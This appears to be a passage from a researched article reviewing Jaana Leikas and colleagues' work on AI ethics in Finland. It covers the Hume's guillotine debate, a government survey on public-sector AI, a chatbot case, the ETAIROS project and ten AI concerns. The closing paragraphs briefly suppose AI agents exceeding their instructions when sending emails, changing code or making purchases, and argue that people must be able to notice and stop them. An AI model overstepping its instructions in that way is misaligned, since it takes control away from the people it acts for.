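Other researchers seem to have cited the framework more than they have used it. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, mention it in one sentence, describing it as work that mainly focused on ethics guidelines. This description fits the comparison of principles but leaves out the scenario and the analysis, which are more original. Saariluoma later cited the framework only to support a general remark about industrialisation and changing morals.

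Khan and colleagues surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries. The principles that most respondents considered significant were transparency (77.8%), accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%), all of which are on the framework's list. But 81.8% named a lack of ethical knowledge as a challenge, even though 77% said their organisations considered ethics in AI work or were developing policies for it. Khan and colleagues also cite McNamara and colleagues, who found no evidence that a professional code of ethics affected software engineers' decisions. VTT likewise tells its customers that ethical guidelines alone do not change developers' behaviour. Leikas and her colleagues hoped that a structured discussion would do more than a list of principles, but only a trial in a company could show whether it does.

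### Hume's gap between facts and values

In the post on competitive advantage, Leikas and Nieminen asked whether AI has the right to make moral choices. Leikas and Saariluoma later asked whether it can make them at all, given that computers process facts. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive how things ought to be from how they are, a principle known as Hume's guillotine. For instance, the fact that smoking causes lung cancer does not imply that people ought to give up smoking without another premise, such as that they ought to protect their health.

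In *Ethics in designing intelligent systems* (2020), a paper for an August 2019 conference, Saariluoma and Leikas argued that ethics consists of rules for action, and that every action has both a factual side and an evaluative, emotional side. They thought Hume was therefore wrong to oppose facts to norms, and that it is better to ask which facts go with which norms. In their view, a designer can combine facts and norms in one system, so Hume's guillotine does not limit the processing of ethical information.

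They argued that a machine can work with descriptions of situations and the norms that apply to them, but cannot initiate ethical rules, because no formal language can express what is relevant. This argument is much less convincing now that language models routinely pick out what matters in a situation described in ordinary words, without anyone having defined relevance for them, and can draft a new ethical rule on request. Whether anyone should follow the rule is a separate question, as it would be if a person had drafted it.

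Saariluoma and Leikas (2020), in *Designing ethical AI in the shadow of Hume's guillotine*, distinguished ethically weak systems, which apply values that people have given them, from ethically strong ones, which would generate new values from facts. They concluded that if Hume is right, strong systems are impossible, but designers can still build weak ones. Saariluoma (2020), in *Hume's Guillotine Resolved*, gives the example of a system that prioritises children over middle-aged people when scheduling surgery. A hospital with too few surgeons has to make choices of this kind, which is another reason to take seriously questions about whom a machine should favour.

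The difficulty with the reply to Hume is that an action can depend on both a fact and a value without either being derived from the other. A doctor who stops smoking after reading about lung cancer acts on a fact and on a wish to stay healthy. The fact did not produce the wish, and a doctor who cared more about smoking than about a long life could accept the same fact and keep smoking.

Saariluoma developed the reply at greater length, without Leikas, in *Hume's guillotine and intelligent technologies* (2021), using an argument from psychology. People have to understand a situation before they can feel anything about it, so emotion and cognition work together. They remember which actions led to good or bad feelings, discuss them with others, and in time agree on rules. For example, governments saw what the coronavirus did in China and elsewhere and closed schools and borders. Saariluoma concludes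 that Hume's guillotine is a "pseudo problem".

This is a plausible account of how people come to have values, but Hume's point is about what would justify them. Hume could also have accepted much of the psychology, since he held that reason informs the passions about the world and serves them. Saariluoma grants that reason cannot dictate what is valuable, which is most of what Hume needs. The coronavirus example has the same gap as the smoking one. Governments with similar facts chose different rules, partly because they weighed infections against schooling and freedom differently.

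The objection does not undermine the more modest claim in the joint papers. A designer can combine facts with values without deriving one from the other, so weak ethical AI is possible even if Hume was right. In the 2019 framework, people likewise choose the values first and then compare them with the facts of a design. Leikas had also kept the facts of a form of life separate from its values in her thesis.

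Saariluoma's case for strong ethical AI is more open to objection. He suggests that a machine could combine facts with information about which situations people find pleasant or unpleasant, and so propose new values for people to discuss. But someone must first decide that pleasant feelings count in favour of an action, and whose feelings count. In the case of the 1990s alarm system, such a machine might learn that the open loudspeaker line made residents uneasy and their relatives calmer. It could not work out from those two facts whether to keep the line. Saariluoma leaves the final decision to people, who would have to apply a value of their own.

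## AI ethics for Finnish government and researchers

In *Tekoäly viranomaistoiminnassa* ("AI in the work of public authorities"), Koivisto, Leikas and colleagues (2019) studied how Finnish public authorities could use AI ethically and what citizens would accept. The Prime Minister's Office commissioned the study and published it on 1 February 2019. VTT coordinated the work, and the universities of Jyväskylä and Helsinki took part. The study also covers software robots, programs that operate an organisation's computer systems much as an employee would.

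Between July and October 2018, the team interviewed 13 organisations under different ministries. Some had relied on automation for years. Kela, which runs Finland's social insurance, made tens of millions of automatic payments a year, including payments for medicines. Its system decided cases without staff only when the decision was in the applicant's favour. The Tax Administration used software robots but not yet machine learning. The Border Guard was planning image recognition to help staff check camera footage, while the Transport Agency preferred to wait until others had tried the technology.

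The team also held three workshops between August and November. In October, participants discussed the ethics of a customer service chatbot, a system that suggests courses to adults, and a system that picks out people with unusual data so that an authority can offer them help before they ask. Participants objected that the researchers' name for this last case, "anomaly detection", was disrespectful to the people the system picked out. In November they discussed how ministries buy AI, using a scenario in which a ministry with no expertise of its own relied on consultants, fell out with its supplier and lost the source code and models.

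### What citizens would accept

In August 2018, 1,031 people aged 18 to 79 answered an online survey for the study. The researchers weighted the answers to match the Finnish population by age, sex and region. Respondents split almost evenly on whether authorities should use more AI, with 44% in favour and 43% against. Few felt strongly, and opinions depended heavily on the task AI would be used for.

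| Use of AI | In favour |
|---|---|
| Pre-filled tax returns | 87% |
| Finding information on authorities' websites | 85% |
| Routine decisions, such as continuing student aid | 72% |
| Monitoring and guidance for goals such as road safety | 70% |
| Chatbots that give advice | 59% |
| Estimating whether an offender will reoffend | 49% |
| Medical diagnosis | 35% |

Koivisto and colleagues suggest that people are more negative about AI when it would significantly affect their own rights. That could explain why respondents viewed AI diagnosis more negatively than AI predictions of reoffending, even though such a prediction can lead to someone losing their freedom. Most respondents probably imagined themselves as patients but not as offenders.

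The survey also asked what AI should be allowed to do. A third of respondents would let it only help enter and process data, and 35% would let it make routine decisions. A fifth would accept a system that makes and carries out decisions, with people stepping in only for difficult cases. The most common worry, named by 65%, was the loss of human discretion, while only 19% feared that decisions would become less fair. Clear rules and limits would make 81% more favourable, and 77% would become more negative if they could not appeal.

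People aged 18 to 24 were the most favourable to AI, and none of them was strongly against it. Yet 80% of them worried about losing human discretion, compared with 56% of those aged 65 to 79. These figures are first impressions, since 65% of all respondents said they did not know enough about how authorities might use AI.

### A chatbot and the seven steps

The chatbot case begins with Matti Meikäläinen, the Finnish equivalent of John Doe. He is 52, lives in the countryside and wants to know which benefit he can apply for. He asks casually, and the chatbot does not understand. When he rephrases the question, the chatbot picks out two keywords and tells him to read the website more carefully. Matti assumes this is the best answer he can get and closes the chat.

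The system in the case follows fixed rules, answers in Finnish and English, and is partly meant to relieve the telephone service. It closely resembles the chatbot that the Finnish Immigration Service introduced in spring 2018. Participants wanted the system to make clear that it was a machine, offer a way to reach a person, and show when a chat turned into official business. They also worried about "Midsummer night syndrome", their name for telling a chatbot things one later regrets.

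The study ends with a seven-step procedure for ethical review, which draws on work in computer ethics by Terrell Bynum. Koivisto and colleagues do not apply it to Matti's case, but a team could do so roughly as follows:

1. **Take an ethical viewpoint.** The team treats Matti as a person with needs and rights, and not just as one fewer telephone call.
2. **Get an exact picture of the case.** It finds out what the chatbot can answer, who uses it and who maintains it.
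3. **Look for the ethical questions and any established solutions.** Matti needs to know that a person can help him, and existing rules on good administration may already require this.
4. **Compare similar cases and imagine an opponent.** A telephone clerk would have asked Matti what he meant. A Swedish speaker could object that the chatbot leaves out one of Finland's two national languages.
5. **Use systematic methods of analysis.** These include professional codes, existing rules, ethical theories and a review of what each group gains and loses. Here the authority saves time and Matti loses the help he needed.
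6. **Draw conclusions.** The team decides which values come first, and might require a link to a clerk after one failed answer.
7. **Think about the future.** It works out how to prevent the same problem in the next service.

Most of this procedure would suit any technology. The fifth step has one item on AI principles, but the published text for it is only a leftover drafting note to add examples from the use cases. The procedure also leaves the ranking of values to the team, as the framework for autonomous systems does.

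A chatbot that uses a modern language model would probably understand Matti's first question. But it might give him a fluent, wrong answer about his benefit, which would be harder for him to spot than a useless one, so the workshop's demand for a human alternative still makes sense.

### ETAIROS

ETAIROS began on 1 June 2019, four months after the government study came out, and ended on 31 August 2025. Its 2019 status report, *Eettinen tekoälyn hyödyntäminen yhteiskunnan ohjauksessa*, sets out four aims: to develop an approach to steering AI and its effects on society, to understand the problems and opportunities in particular settings, to test ways of designing and training ethical AI, and to produce practices for governing it.

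According to the Research Council of Finland, Jyrki Nummenmaa of Tampere University led the consortium. The other members were VTT, the universities of Helsinki, Jyväskylä and Turku, and the company 4FRONT. Leikas managed VTT's part, which received the most money in the later years. Forskning.fi's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)* lists grants for 2022–2025 that add up to about €2.1 million, of which €962,980 went to VTT under Leikas's name.

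The project's themes ranged from home care for older people to transport and national defence. Under the public safety theme, the researchers planned to ask whether anyone could build a system that learns from live data and keeps an up-to-date picture of what people are doing, and how such a system could be ethical. This would be a mild version of the surveillance that the same status report warns could follow and direct people's lives.

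For a policy brief, ETAIROS researchers interviewed decision-makers in government and business. They found that the rules and other means of steering AI were still incomplete, which slowed the adoption of new technology. They proposed a national growth programme for AI, closer cooperation between sectors, better assessment of AI's effects, and more training. Ethics was thus partly a way to increase the use of AI, much as Leikas and Nieminen had presented it to companies.

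Leikas reported the project's findings on local government in a chapter of *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022), a book for the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. Municipalities blamed their slow adoption of AI on gaps in regulation, skills and training, as well as poor data, small budgets and ethical worries. Hardly any had trained their staff to use AI systems, and the few that had were considered pioneers.

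Another ETAIROS report proposed a model for governing AI called OSKI, a Finnish acronym for participatory, applicable, comprehensive and institutionalised. VTT presents it as an ideal type, a description of what good governance with all four qualities would look like, so an administration would still have to work out who does what.

AuroraAI was a national programme intended to help people going through a life event find services from several providers at once. In *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, researchers from VTT, Aalto University and George Mason University worked with people from the Ministry of Finance and the Digital and Population Data Services Agency to examine the programme. They argue that sustainable public AI requires discussion between developers, decision-makers, the organisations that deploy it, users and the wider public. The ministry had launched the preliminary work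 on AuroraAI in 2018, so the paper was not an outside evaluation.

The later publications moved from principles to the difficulties of applying them. The article by Lanne, Nieminen and Leikas dealt with organisational tensions. Karvonen, Leikas and colleagues wrote about problems in the ethical assessment of emerging technologies, with the planned CityVerse as their case. People who assess such a plan have no users to observe and must judge promises instead, a problem Leikas had earlier taken up from Lucivero. The project's 45-page final report, *Tekoäly yhteiskunnassa*, came out in 2025 and covers the ethical and social sustainability of AI.

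There is little evidence of how much this work changed. *Suomi.fi's Materials in order of publication, from newest to oldest*, part of a state guide for developers of digital services, links to an ETAIROS blog post by Marika Lanne on listening to stakeholders. VTT has counted 58 downloads of the article on tensions and nine of the final report, although people may have found them elsewhere. Under "Key findings", VTT's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society* still describes what ETAIROS "will" do, though it marks the project as finished. No public source names an authority that altered or dropped an AI system because of the project.

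### The Ethics Exercise Tool

Members of FCAI's Ethics Advisory Board built a tool for researchers who develop AI. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Leikas and Floréen describe it as a set of questions for teams to discuss. Teams use it before a project starts, while they plan, carry out and communicate the research, and after the project ends. It can cover a single project or a whole research programme. One reason to use it is that more and more funders and publications require researchers to consider the effects of their work.

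The questions follow the four parts of responsible research and innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Asking them might uncover the privacy problem in an example from the book by Ailisto and colleagues. In it, Peter Ylén describes how AI could combine health, school and employment records to help young people at risk of social exclusion. An employment official who saw only a list of recommended services could still guess that a client has mental health problems.

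A team that anticipates consequences would look for that kind of leak. A reflexive team would also question the assumption that official records contain the causes of exclusion, which Ylén says they often do not. An inclusive one would ask young people whether they want this sort of help. A responsive team might then give up individual recommendations and use the data only for research, after removing names and other identifying details. Ylén considers this the most ethical option.

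Leikas and Floréen argue that researchers cannot outsource ethical reflection because it depends on context. Biased data, for example, may hardly matter unless someone acts on it. The people working on a problem know such details best, so Leikas and Floréen hold them responsible for answering the ethical questions it raises. Leikas had already written for FCAI that ethical issues in AI are specific to each case, may be temporary and can even be negotiable.

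This is a good reason for researchers to take part, but a weaker reason to leave the answers to them. They also have a stake in the project going ahead, and may be slow to notice assumptions they all share. In the parliamentary chapter, Leikas says designers should analyse ethical dilemmas with stakeholders and ethics experts. The tool's questions on inclusion are consistent with this, but the team decides whom to invite and what to do with the answers.

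Leikas and Floréen do not say how many teams have used the tool or give an example of a project that changed because of it. They do say that FCAI continuously asks researchers for feedback. Leikas also recommended the tool's four viewpoints to members of parliament, which took the idea beyond researchers but is not evidence that it worked.

### From underuse to ten concerns

Leikas opens the chapter for parliament by arguing that, because people expect so much of AI, failing to use it can be ethically questionable and even a danger to society. The obstacles to using it include excessive caution, a lack of skills and uncertainty about how to act responsibly. Leikas also warns that using AI could deepen inequalities of power and wealth.

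Leikas thinks this makes public trust essential. Citing the OECD, she notes that Finns trust their government but have relatively little sense that they can influence it. She proposes online platforms where citizens can find out what algorithms do, and panels of people from different backgrounds to discuss new technology. She doubts that ethical principles achieve much alone, because they are open to interpretation and mostly help companies appear ethical. The chapter also repeats the 2019 blog post's complaint that people are too quick to look for ethical problems.

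Two years later Leikas wrote mostly about problems. Leikas, in *Ten common challenges for AI*, which FCAI first published on 6 June 2024, discusses these concerns:

| Concern | Main point |
|---|---|
| Redistribution of power | Platform companies gain power at the expense of democratic institutions |
| Renewal of work tasks | Language models may threaten middle-class jobs and people's sense of worth |
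| Increasing inequality | People who cannot understand AI or use online services fall behind |
| Distorted data | Algorithms can take on the prejudices of the people who develop them |
| Mass surveillance | Cameras and combined databases identify people, and future systems may read their emotions |
| Profiling and automated decisions | Decisions ignore people's circumstances and are hard to challenge |
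| Disinformation | Fake text, voices and video weaken trust in facts and institutions |
| Manipulation | Social media and artificial relationships exploit people, including the lonely |
| Bubbling | Algorithms show people views that they already hold |
| Humanity 2.0 | People come to see human beings as data |

The treatment of work is uneven. Leikas cites a 2023 study of 900 people by VTT and the engineers' union TEK, which found that AI was a concern but not a major threat. But in the next item she calls for a fair transition to a "post-labour society", as if it were already coming. In the item on inequality she suggests, more practically, that people who struggle with online services could speak to a bot instead of writing, which might be an improvement for Matti.

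The EU's AI Act, which Leikas called "upcoming", entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned subliminal and deliberately manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An artificial companion that merely keeps a lonely person talking could fall outside the ban.

Leikas also welcomed the ban in Finland's Administrative Procedure Act on automated decisions in cases that need individual consideration. The largest group in the 2018 survey favoured a similar limit, accepting AI for routine decisions only. The third of respondents who wanted AI only to help with data would consider even this limit too permissive.

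The technology has changed more. In 2024, Leikas wrote that machines cannot tell true from false and can only work out the next word statistically. Language models still produce false statements, but they can also look up sources, run calculations and correct their own mistakes, so her description is no longer adequate. In 2019, the ETAIROS status report described general AI as "out of sight". It defined general AI partly by self-understanding, which is hard to test. But it also listed health care, banking and document handling as separate uses of narrow AI, and a single model can now work in all three.

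Loss of control over advanced AI is not among the ten concerns. In the parliamentary chapter, Leikas expressly set aside questions about superintelligence. She mentioned a growing worry that people are losing control of AI development, but explained it as a political problem in which algorithms weaken the legitimacy of public decisions and increase imbalances of power. The introduction to the ten concerns includes a complaint that public debate produces abstract scenarios that are hard to make concrete. This may be why she left out loss of control.

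None of the newer titles that VTT lists for Leikas is about loss of control either. They include a 2025 media piece on digital democracy and the power of words. But loss of control has become a more concrete subject now that people let AI systems send emails, change code and make purchases for them. If such a system exceeds its instructions, someone has to notice and be able to stop it. Leikas and her co-authors raised the same issue in 2019 with the operator who watches three ferries at once.
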